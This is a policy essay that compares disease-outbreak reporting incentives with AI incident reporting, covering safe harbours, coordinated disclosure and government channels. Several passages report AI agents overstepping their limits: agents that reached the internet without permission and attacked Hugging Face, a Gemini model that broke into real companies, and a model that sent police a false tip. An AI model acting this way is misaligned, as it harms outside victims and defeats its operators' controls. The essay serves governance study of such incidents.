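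The nuclear model only partly fits AI. The United States has fewer than 100 commercial reactors, and government inspectors stationed at the plants can question a retraction. An AI regulator would usually depend on the developer's own logs, so a developer could withdraw a notice because it had become embarrassing, and there might be nobody able to object. The regulator should therefore be able to demand the evidence behind a retraction and should keep the original notice on file.

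Publishing every first notice would also be riskier for AI than for most pump failures. A notice that identifies an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, and newspapers may report an accusation more prominently than its retraction. A regulator could keep first notices confidential for a fixed period, while still warning anyone who needs to protect a system, and then publish them with any corrections or retractions.

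## Do penalties for reporting lead countries and companies to conceal?

A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists within days, while much of the benefit of the warning goes to its neighbours. Similarly, an AI developer that admits its model broke into someone else's computers exposes itself to lawsuits and investigations, and the admission mainly helps other people protect themselves.

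### When silence pays

Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, treat the problem as a game in which a government decides how hard to look for disease and whether to report what it finds. A simpler version shows how the incentive works. Suppose that reporting an outbreak brings sanctions costing *S* and outside help worth *A*. If the government stays silent, others find out anyway with probability *q*. It then suffers the same sanctions plus a further loss *P*, because importers no longer trust it. Silence is cheaper for the government if

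*q* < (*S* − *A*)/(*S* + *P*).

If sanctions cost a government $100 million, help is worth $10 million and the loss of trust from being caught costs another $50 million, the government does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 60%. An early warning might save neighbouring countries $500 million, but that would not change the decision of a government that counts only its own losses.

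A government is more tempted to conceal an outbreak before it is confirmed. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a suspected outbreak is real, and that reporting it now would lead importers to stop $20 million of trade before a laboratory could rule out the disease. Waiting for the laboratory gives the government a 75% chance of avoiding that loss, which saves it $15 million on average. If the disease is real, much of the harm from waiting falls on other countries.

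A government can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Countries that expect sanctions for reporting an outbreak, or that could do little to contain one, have less reason to pay for disease surveillance. If they don't detect an outbreak, they have nothing to conceal, and nobody can accuse them of breaking a reporting rule.

### Mad cow disease in Canada and Brazil

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that people can catch by eating infected beef. On 20 May 2003 Canada announced that one breeding cow in northern Alberta had tested positive. Canada was then the world's third-largest beef exporter, with foreign sales of about C$4.1 billion in 2002, according to *Mad cow disease and beef trade* (Poulin and Boame). Exports fell to almost nothing in June, July and August.

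Nearly 30 countries closed their borders to Canadian beef. The Maclean's article *U.S. Outbreak of BSE Might Help Canadian Beef Producers* (2004) put the lost export sales at C$1.6 billion in seven months, even though the United States, which normally bought 77% of the exports, had agreed to take some boneless cuts again. Carlberg and Brewin, in *Managing an Industry in Crisis*, estimate the industry's total loss at C$5.5 billion.

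Canada had helped create the rule that hurt it. After Britain's large BSE epidemic, the Canadian government banned beef from any country with a single case, and most other countries did the same. The Western Producer's *Old BSE policy haunts Canada* (2003) reports that William Leiss, a risk expert at the University of Calgary, said nobody had considered the economic risk of this "one-case-and-you're-out policy". When the United States found its first case in December 2003, more than 50 governments, including Canada's, restricted American beef within hours.

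A rule like this costs an importing country very little and protects its consumers. But it treats a country with one detected case as far more dangerous than a country that has tested hardly any cattle, which gives farmers and governments a reason to hide cases. Ralph Klein, then premier of Alberta, said in 2004 that any self-respecting rancher would have "shot, shovelled and shut up". Neither the farmer nor Canada had hidden the case.

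Brazil reported its first case much more slowly. A 13-year-old cow died in the state of Paraná in December 2010, and a Brazilian laboratory got a positive result in June 2012. Brazil notified WOAH that December, almost six months after the positive result, once a British reference laboratory had confirmed it. Officials said that an accident at one laboratory had overloaded the others and that the cow had not been a priority because it was not a typical case. That could well be true, but a government that wanted to put off an export ban might have given the same explanation, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference. Several countries, including China and Japan, suspended imports once they heard.

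Brazil later accepted automatic penalties. Under an agreement with China, which buys about half of Brazil's beef exports, Brazil must itself suspend shipments as soon as it confirms a case of BSE. It did so for about ten days in 2019, more than three months in 2021 and four weeks in 2023. All of these cases were atypical BSE, a form that seems to arise spontaneously in old cattle.

The automatic suspension gives China some assurance that it will hear about cases promptly. It also makes the sanction certain, and because suspensions have differed in length, Brazil cannot predict how long one will last. A suspension that ended on a fixed date if tests found no further cases would have kept most of the protection and given Brazil less reason to fear a positive result.

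### Travel bans after Omicron

In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa identified a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and told the public the next day. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries on 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. From 29 November until the end of the year, the United States barred entry to most foreign travellers coming from eight countries in the region.

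Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the travel bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. A country with just as many infections but worse laboratories could have missed the variant and avoided a ban.

Governments that imposed bans could reply that they did not yet know how dangerous Omicron was, and that even a few days' delay might help hospitals prepare. This argument was reasonable on 26 November but became much weaker once the variant turned up in countries the bans did not cover. The American restrictions still lasted another month.

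South Africa and Canada both reported outbreaks promptly and were penalised for it. Their experience doesn't show whether other governments concealed outbreaks to avoid similar penalties.

### What reporting records show

Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, looked for such an effect in how promptly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. According to the summary by Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024) in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, countries especially vulnerable to trade or travel barriers tended to report later, as did those with stronger domestic political opposition. Both patterns remained after Worsnop accounted for countries' ability to detect outbreaks.

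This is better evidence than a list of notorious cases because it separates inability to report from unwillingness to report. But Worsnop could not time outbreaks that never became public, so the data leave out the most successful cases of concealment.

Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied how reports of bacterial meningitis from 54 African countries changed when the incentives to report changed. Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated after an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. The vaccine was too expensive for many pilgrims, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. A government that reported cases could therefore make the journey harder for its citizens. The incentive reversed in 1996 when WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised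 vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

| Period | Consequence of reporting meningitis | Yearly change in the share of countries reporting cases, compared with the trend before 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1995 | Possible trouble for pilgrims | Down 5.0 percentage points |
| 1997–2002 | Access to subsidised vaccine | Up 6.2 percentage points |

Measles reporting showed no similar shifts, so a general change in African health services is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers used measles as a control, the fall in reporting linked to the pilgrimage rules shrank to 3.4 points and became statistically weak, while the rise linked to help grew slightly to 6.6 points. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the pilgrimage rules discouraged it.

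The "meningitis belt" is a group of 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. Reporting fell much less there than elsewhere, probably because Saudi officials would not have believed a belt country that claimed to have no cases. Silence was more believable from countries outside the belt, and their reporting also rose sharply once countries began receiving vaccine in response to reports.

Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study cannot prove cause and effect. Meningitis comes in waves, and both policies followed large epidemics. In a quiet year, a country outside the belt might have reported no cases because it had none. WHO also standardised its reporting methods in 1996. The researchers expected this change to help belt countries most, so it cannot easily explain the larger rise elsewhere.

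### What officials say

A survey for the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) suggests that inability, rather than fear of penalties, may keep countries from reporting animal disease. *Identifying barriers to notification of terrestrial and aquatic animal diseases in Asia-Pacific* (Ernst) describes the survey, which invited 136 officials from 28 countries and territories in late 2024 and received 82 valid responses. Officials who rated their organisation's capability and knowledge more highly were more likely to say they intended to notify. Together, these two ratings explained 37% of the variation in intentions.

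Neither officials' confidence that trading partners would respond within WOAH's standards nor the perceived risk of notifying predicted their intentions to notify. Half of the officials named reduced access to foreign markets as the greatest risk, but 16% thought there was no risk. When Ernst asked what was most likely to delay a notice, the officials mentioned diagnosis and laboratory confirmation 30 times, decision-making and administration 20 times, and surveillance and reporting systems 15 times.

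If lack of skill is the main obstacle, training and laboratory equipment will do more good than promises of gentler treatment. But the survey is weak evidence that sanctions do not matter, partly because it left out the countries most easily suspected of concealment. Ernst excluded countries that had submitted no routine reports for about three years, reasoning that they probably faced different barriers.

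The officials were also describing their own intentions to an organisation whose rules require them to notify. Anonymity probably made them more candid, but few veterinary officials would readily say that they planned to break the rules. The person who prepares a notice may also not be the one who can stop it, since Ernst's administrative barriers include approval by senior officials or ministers. If a minister delayed a report for a week because of beef exports, the delay would appear in the survey as a slow approval process.

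The survey also had only 82 responses. The correlation between perceived risk and the intention to notify was −0.11, which is the direction one would expect if fear discouraged reporting. But with a sample this small, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.32 and 0.11. The survey therefore suggests that a very strong effect is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

People who investigate human outbreaks in the same region describe more pressure. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 trained field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories, and interviewed 16 of them. These are the shares who thought each barrier had a high impact on reporting:

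| Barrier | High impact |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | 50% |
| Staff fear punishment for reporting, or blame for the outbreak | 43% |
| Fear of media exposure | 41% |
| Pressure on staff not to report | 39% |
| Fear of economic damage | 36% |

One epidemiologist had investigated cholera in a town that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another described provincial officials who stopped a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, from reaching the national government, apparently because it would have caused trouble for the head of a hospital. So a national government may be willing to report an outbreak but never learn of it. Most of the respondents in high-income countries, of whom there were only eight, thought economic fears had no impact. All the respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the region.

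The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Lack of staff came first among the epidemiologists too, and a shortage of laboratories can explain most ordinary delays. Fear of sanctions probably matters most in the few outbreaks that threaten a large export industry or a tourist season, and a survey about typical notifications would easily miss those outbreaks.

### Changing the incentive

The formula above gives a rough way to compare remedies. Using the same invented figures, the table shows how likely discovery must be before reporting leads to a smaller expected loss than silence.

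| Change | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Importers halve their sanctions | 40% |
| Help for countries that report rises from $10 million to $40 million | 40% |
| The extra loss for concealment doubles to $100 million | 45% |
| Importers impose $40 million of the sanctions on suspicion alone, even if the country is silent | 45% |

The last row corresponds to what Laxminarayan and Malani call "preemptive sanctions", which are imposed because of fears of an outbreak instead of a confirmed report. They make silence less attractive because the silent country is already under sanctions. They would also punish countries without the disease, so they are a poor tool unless importers have good grounds for suspicion.

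A farmer who expects officials to kill the herd and pay nothing has a strong reason to hide a sick animal. The Institute of Medicine's *Infectious Disease Movement in a Borderless World* (2010) notes that the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) publishes guidance on compensation because compensation is important for timely and accurate reporting.

The amount of compensation affects both reporting and prevention. If a healthy cow is worth $1,000 and the government pays $600 for each cow it culls, a farmer who reports an infection loses $400 per animal. If it pays $1,200, the farmer could profit from an infection and has little reason to spend money on preventing one. This is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Britain limits it in avian influenza outbreaks by paying for birds that are still healthy when officials cull a flock, but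 not for birds that are already sick or dead, so a poultry farmer who delays reporting loses compensation as the virus spreads. The rule does less to reward prevention, which a government could encourage separately by paying less to farms that ignored basic precautions.

Compensation for dead animals would not have solved Canada's problem, because nearly all of the losses came from closed borders. Canadian governments transferred about C$2 billion to the beef sector over two years, but they decided on much of this after the crisis began, so a farmer deciding whether to report a sick cow in early 2003 could not have counted on it. Despite the aid, producers later filed four class actions accusing the federal government of negligence over BSE and seeking C$7 billion, according to iNFOnews' *A timeline of events in Canada’s 2003 mad cow crisis*.

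**Limits on sanctions.** The International Health Regulations require control measures to be no more restrictive than necessary to protect health. In *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, Baker and Fidler (2006) doubted that countries would obey this rule any better than they had obeyed similar ones. The 2009 influenza pandemic justified their doubts. WHO advised four times against closing borders or limiting travel, but a later survey of 56 countries found that two had closed their borders to citizens of affected states and half had told their own citizens not to travel there.

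Rules could not have prevented all the damage even if every government had obeyed them, because private customers can also stay away, as they did during India's 1994 plague scare. After the 2009 outbreak was first noticed in Mexico, almost a million travellers cancelled trips there, which cost its tourist industry an estimated $2.8 billion.

The remaining approach is to use outside detection to make concealment less likely to succeed. WOAH's staff search news and other unofficial sources for signs of animal disease, and ask a country's delegate to explain anything that does not match its official reports. Ernst cites an analysis that found these enquiries prompted between 12% and 22% of immediate notifications from 2005 to 2009. Some of those countries may have been slow or unaware rather than secretive.

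Human health authorities depend on outside detection even more. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* attributes China's initial silence about SARS to fears for its economy and trade. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the first information came from phone and internet messages in Guangdong province and from ProMED-mail, a private reporting network. The Chinese government acknowledged the outbreak after WHO asked about it. By about 2012, unofficial reports were prompting most of WHO's outbreak investigations, according to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*.

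The same review warns that false rumours can bring unwarranted sanctions, particularly for poor countries that lack the laboratories to disprove them. Better laboratories let an honest country report sooner and disprove false rumours sooner.

### What an AI developer loses by reporting

Several losses can deter AI developers from reporting incidents, much as border closures can deter countries. In December 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, held a closed discussion with 36 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists reputational damage, legal liability and regulatory scrutiny as the main deterrents to disclosure. Participants thought that punitive rules would discourage disclosure and that purely voluntary systems would miss serious harms. The discussion produced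 opinions rather than measurements, though the participants included people from leading AI companies.

An incident report can give plaintiffs a date, a description of the failure and sometimes an admission that staff had seen earlier signs. Customers may move to a competitor whose models behave no better but whose incidents are still unknown, and investors may value the company less for the same reason. A regulator that receives a voluntary report may ask for documents and find other violations in them.

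A report of dangerous capability is different, because the main penalty is often delay. The developer may have to postpone the model's release to add safeguards while competitors release theirs. Yet a warning that a model is unusually good at hacking also advertises how advanced it is, whereas announcing that an agent attacked a health agency's website doesn't attract customers. This may be one reason why OpenAI told the public within a day that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, while developers took weeks or months to disclose several break-ins by their models.

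Like governments, developers can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. A company that tests little, keeps logs for only a few days or never reviews old agent runs will find fewer incidents, so the law may require it to report fewer. This would be harder to punish than deliberate concealment, and could be more dangerous, because nobody would be trying to fix the undiscovered problems.

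It is unclear whether fear of penalties delayed reports of the 2026 incidents. The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI after the company reported the Hugging Face breach, but the breach was already public, so the office might have asked the same questions without a report. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it had needed time to investigate. As with Brazil's overloaded laboratories, this explanation is plausible, but a company afraid of the consequences would probably say the same.

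In that case most of the public anger concerned the delay, which suggests that an early notice would have harmed OpenAI less than the late one did. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a developer deciding in August would also have considered that Services Australia, which had noticed nothing, might never find out. OpenAI resembled a country outside the meningitis belt, because others would have taken its silence to mean that nothing had happened.

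### Would a safe harbour shield negligence?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that those who report early and candidly will face no penalty, or a smaller one, for what they report. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends piloting one for AI developers. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, September 2026) adds that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach had not met the state's threshold for a mandatory report. A developer in that position that reported anyway would be giving evidence against itself with no legal duty to do so.

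The Future Society's report recommends an antitrust safe harbour, which would let companies exchange safety information without breaking competition law but would not protect a company from its regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they participated in good faith. A developer that withheld information would then risk losing the money not yet returned.

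An AI regulator that receives a report can promise not to impose a fine. WOAH cannot offer the same protection to countries that report to it, because importing countries decide on the sanctions.

Critics can fairly object that this would protect careless companies. A developer could run dangerous tests with poor controls, promptly report whatever went wrong, and count on the reports to shield it from penalties. Overpaying farmers for culled cattle creates the same moral hazard. A company could also wait until a journalist called, then report everything to claim protection, which could make it harder for its victims to recover their losses.

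American aviation has dealt with many of these problems. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. The FAA will waive a fine or licence suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days. This gives little protection to pilots who are reckless or repeatedly careless, because the mistake must have been inadvertent and not involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years.

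The word "inadvertent" would be harder to apply to a company. No one at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff had restarted the evaluations in July after two warnings and an outage. A safe harbour that excused the whole episode because nobody meant any harm would also protect the decision to restart, which most needed scrutiny.

A narrower version could protect the report but leave the conduct open to punishment. The regulator would agree not to use the report as evidence or to fine the company for an honest first notice that turned out to be wrong. It could still penalise poor controls if it could prove them from logs, interviews or the victim's records. Victims would keep their right to sue. This only works if the logs survive, because otherwise a company could confess in a protected report and delete the other evidence. GovAI's brief also recommends specifying what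 data developers must preserve.

Protection should also expire quickly, perhaps 72 hours after a developer records an incident internally. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would have come far too late to qualify. A developer that reported only after outsiders had found the incident would get no protection.

The main weakness of a narrow safe harbour is that it gives developers less incentive to report. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, including $8 million in fines, and being caught concealing it would cost $50 million. Without protection, concealment is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 40%. A safe harbour that removes only the fines lowers that threshold to 24%. The company would still save money on average by concealing an incident that outsiders had only a 10% chance of finding.

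So a safe harbour would help most with incidents that outsiders have a fair chance of discovering. Regulators could raise that chance by making it easier to trace an agent to its developer, as GovAI also recommends. A reliable identifier would have let the RubyGems maintainers ask OpenAI about the suspicious packages in May.

Offering help as well as leniency may encourage reporting. In the meningitis study, countries reported more when reporting brought them vaccine. A regulator could offer a developer technical help with containment, or a secure way to warn victims in other countries. These would be worth less to a large AI company than vaccine was to a poor country facing an epidemic, so the response would probably be smaller.

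Leniency also applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it. An American safe harbour would not bind the European Commission or an Australian court, so a developer whose agent entered systems in several countries would have to consider the strictest of them before reporting to any.

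## Who should be told while the facts are uncertain?

An unconfirmed report is worth sending to someone who can do something the sender cannot, such as search other logs or fix a flaw. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely and a mistake harder to correct. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that AI companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change.

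### What each recipient can do

An affected organisation can usually do more with weak evidence than anyone else, because it can protect its own systems before anyone knows exactly what happened. If the notice turns out to be wrong, its staff have lost a few hours. It is also unlikely to leak the news, because few organisations want to reveal a weakness in their own systems.

Sometimes the affected organisation has little chance of finding out by itself. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The police depended on Anthropic to tell them because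 a false tip can look much like a real one.

A regulator can compare reports from several developers and may see a pattern where each developer sees only one odd event. It can also demand records, which is partly why developers are wary of it. Hoefer points out that both prosecutors and plaintiffs could use a candid report. Reports to governments do not always stay private, as the Australian government's release of its Medicare emails showed. California reduces this risk by exempting critical safety incident reports from public records requests.

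When the sign is a worrying test score, there is no victim to tell, and a government technical institute is often the best body to tell first. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), can repeat the test or design a better one, and neither can fine the developer. However, a leaked test record could teach attackers a working method. The institute's independence also matters. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that shares a tentative result with CAISSI may therefore have to assume that political officials will hear about it.

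Rival developers who are told of a suspicion can check whether their own models have the same problem. This is particularly useful when they share a supplier. Several used Irregular, whose faulty hacking exercise led Gemini into the systems of three real companies. But a rival could also use the suspicion to win customers, or learn from it that a dangerous capability is within reach.

Other governments can warn agencies and companies that have never dealt with the developer. They could also restrict the developer's products because of an unconfirmed report, as many governments restricted travel after South Africa reported Omicron. If the notice describes an unrepaired flaw, a foreign intelligence service could exploit that flaw.

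A public warning can reach victims whom nobody else can identify. When RubyGems announced the attack on its repository in May, it did not know whether the attackers had obtained any users' access keys, and the announcement gave all users a reason to check. The case for an unconfirmed warning is much weaker when people can do nothing to protect themselves.

### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers have an established practice of telling some people before others, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first privately tells its maker, or a coordinating organisation if the flaw affects several makers. The finder publishes the details later, often after 90 days, so that the makers have time to fix the flaw but cannot ignore it forever.

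O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this process for AI. A dual-use capability, in their sense, is one that poses a serious risk to public safety or security, though defenders may be able to use it as well. Their process has four steps:

1. **A finder gets evidence of a capability.** The finder could be the developer or an independent researcher.
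2. **The finder reports to a coordinator.** This is a clearing house inside the US government, which receives both compulsory and voluntary reports and picks out the noteworthy ones.
3. **The coordinator alerts defenders.** These are mainly government agencies, in working groups with a lead agency for each type of risk. They analyse the report further and respond, with help from AI companies and the firms that supply computing power.
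4. **The information becomes public later.** The process is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before then.

In one example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking. The government and the developer then use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. In a second example, improvements to a freely available biological design tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, so governments track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

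The comparison with software flaws works less well for the second example. Repairing a flaw usually ends the danger, which gives the finder a natural date for publishing. A dangerous capability may have no repair, and other developers' models may acquire it within months whether or not anyone publishes. The coordinator would have to judge when secrecy had stopped helping defenders, and a developer might prefer that the coordinator never reach that conclusion.

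The proposal also assumes that usable tests exist, which was optimistic because first scores often mislead. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that if the definition of a dual-use capability is vague, companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while those that fear their reports will fall outside legal protection may report too little. Many of the experts they interviewed independently complained that existing definitions were too vague.

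Parts of this system now exist, but there is little sign of a single clearing house that sorts reports and passes them to a designated agency for each risk. An executive order from October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government their safety test results, and the proposal was partly meant to improve on that arrangement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers have since set up an exchange among themselves, and federal agencies have published guidance on how to notify them.

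*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes a more active role for the government. A developer would promptly notify a government agency, the agency would take steps to contain the incident, and the developer would later improve its defences. This could help when a developer is slow or overwhelmed, but the agency would need staff who understood the developer's systems well enough not to make things worse.

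### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to the developers' exchange in March 2025. As of May 2026, six companies were taking part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law.

Under the agreement, members may share information only about vulnerabilities in AI models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. For example, if one member finds that a style of prompt gets its model to give instructions for a nerve agent, another member may try the prompt on its own model and block it, but may not use the information to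 advertise that its own model is safer.

These limits make it easier to share a suspicion that may be wrong. The Forum reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies in its first year, but it does not describe them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members share unconfirmed signs promptly or mostly exchange finished findings.

The exchange also has gaps. No Chinese developer belongs to it, although Chinese companies make many of the most capable models that anyone can download. An agent that attacks an outside company fits the three categories only indirectly, as evidence of hacking ability or autonomy. The agreement also doesn't help the company under attack, because it only covers developers. The Forum wants to admit other developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

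### Whom to tell in Washington

On 9 October 2026 the US government's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, before the government had decided how to receive the reports. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force's leaders then warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

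The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs, to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Stan adds that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. That window closes in mid-February 2027.

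The next day three federal bodies published their own guidance: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

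The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. By these definitions, OpenAI could have had something to report in late May, when it saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

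A worrying test score would usually fall outside both definitions, because a model that hacks a practice target on request is following instructions. An attack in which a criminal tricks an agent into misbehaving would also fall outside them. Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks, but it is unclear whether it will also cover a capability that a developer only suspects.

The guidance also leaves open who does what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, still lists as future work how to share information about incidents and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. A developer may also care which of the three bodies it tells. The NSA sometimes exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, while CISA's job is defence, so a foreign victim might reasonably prefer that an unrepaired flaw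 be reported to CISA.

By November the task force was talking more about encouraging disclosure. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that on 12 November it discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that officials advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report voluntarily. Emergent is a software vendor, and the Reuters account mentions no new legal protection, so a developer would be unwise to rely on this claim.

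The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to lapse on 11 December 2026, shields companies from liability when they share certain technical signs of an attack with each other or the government.

### How WHO handles unconfirmed reports

WHO has rules for handling information that may be false and that a government would rather keep quiet. Under the International Health Regulations, it may consider reports from unofficial sources, such as news articles and doctors' messages, and can keep a source's identity confidential with good reason. WHO assesses a report and then asks the country to verify it, and the country has 24 hours to give an initial reply. WHO also offers to help assess the danger, and if the country refuses that help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries if the risk is large enough.

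WHO treats information from the country itself more protectively. It may use an official notification to verify and assess the event and to offer help, but it does not normally pass the information on to all other countries until at least one of these conditions holds:

- WHO has declared an international emergency;
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries;
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out; or
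- travel or trade makes immediate international measures necessary.

WHO must consult the country before it shares the information. It may also inform the public if news of the event is already out and people need a reliable account.

The same confidentiality covers consultations, in which a country asks for advice on an event it does not yet know enough about to assess. A health ministry with six unexplained cases of pneumonia can therefore talk to WHO without formally declaring anything.

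WHO's own timeline of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how the verification process worked. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a local health commission's online statement about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received some on 3 January. On 5 January, while the cause was still unknown, it alerted all member states and published a notice. This was fast, but it depended on the local commission having posted its statement online.

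Confidentiality encourages governments to report early, but neighbouring countries may lose days they could have used to prepare. The conditions for ending secrecy reduce this problem because they are set in advance and WHO, rather than the reporting country, judges whether they have been met. An AI developer that confides in a government usually has no similar assurance about who else will be told.

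### Channels between governments for AI

After a summit in September 2026, the United States said that it and China would set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

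| | WHO | US–China channel | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly every country | Two governments | Six countries and ten companies |
| What prompts a message | A possible international emergency, or a rumour that WHO wants checked | An AI incident; no public definition | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 24 hours after a country assesses the event | None made public | None |
| Outside checks | WHO can seek verification and offer help | None made public | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

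The US–China channel connects the governments of the two countries with the most advanced AI developers, so it could matter a great deal if an AI agent from one country entered the other's power grid. A quick message that the intrusion was unintended might prevent retaliation, but the recipient might not believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

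The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing uncertain news between rivals. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They had to do this even if they did not know the cause. If the US–China channel has a similar rule for AI, neither government has published it.

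The Paris Call includes companies, which usually know about an incident before any government does. But it sets no deadline, so a signatory could investigate for months and still claim to have kept its promise.

### Why someone has to be on duty

A report does little good until somebody with authority reads it, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia showed. If reports arrive at random times at an office that is open from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays, about three-quarters of them will arrive while it is closed. The average wait before anyone could read a report is about 15 hours, and a report sent on Friday evening could wait 64 hours. The average wait is about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra took, in its median run, to get through the UK's hardest simulated network.

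The International Health Regulations require every country to have a national focal point that WHO can reach at any time. A contact point for AI incidents also has to verify who sent a message, because anyone can send an email claiming to come from OpenAI. If the two sides have already exchanged phone numbers, they can do this with one call. NIST recommends that developers also create channels for receiving reports from affected outsiders. The RubyGems maintainers could have used such a channel in May if they had known which developer to contact.

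The receiving body also needs a rule for passing unverified reports upwards. Without one, a junior official who receives an alarming but doubtful message has a good reason to check it first, since waking a minister over a false alarm is embarrassing. Services Australia checked OpenAI's email before telling the rest of the government. A good rule would depend on how bad the harm would be if the report were true and how quickly it could grow. It could require staff to pass on the most serious reports within an hour, marked as unverified.

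Such a rule should also separate the people who may act on a report from those who may announce it. Security agencies need to hear about a suspected intrusion early, but a minister who hears at the same time may come under pressure to comment before anyone knows whether it happened. Computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how far recipients may share information. The labels range from red, for direct recipients only, to clear, which anyone may share. A sender could mark a first notice red and relax the label as the facts became firmer, though the protocol is only a convention and would not stop a determined leaker.

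## How well does disease reporting fit AI?

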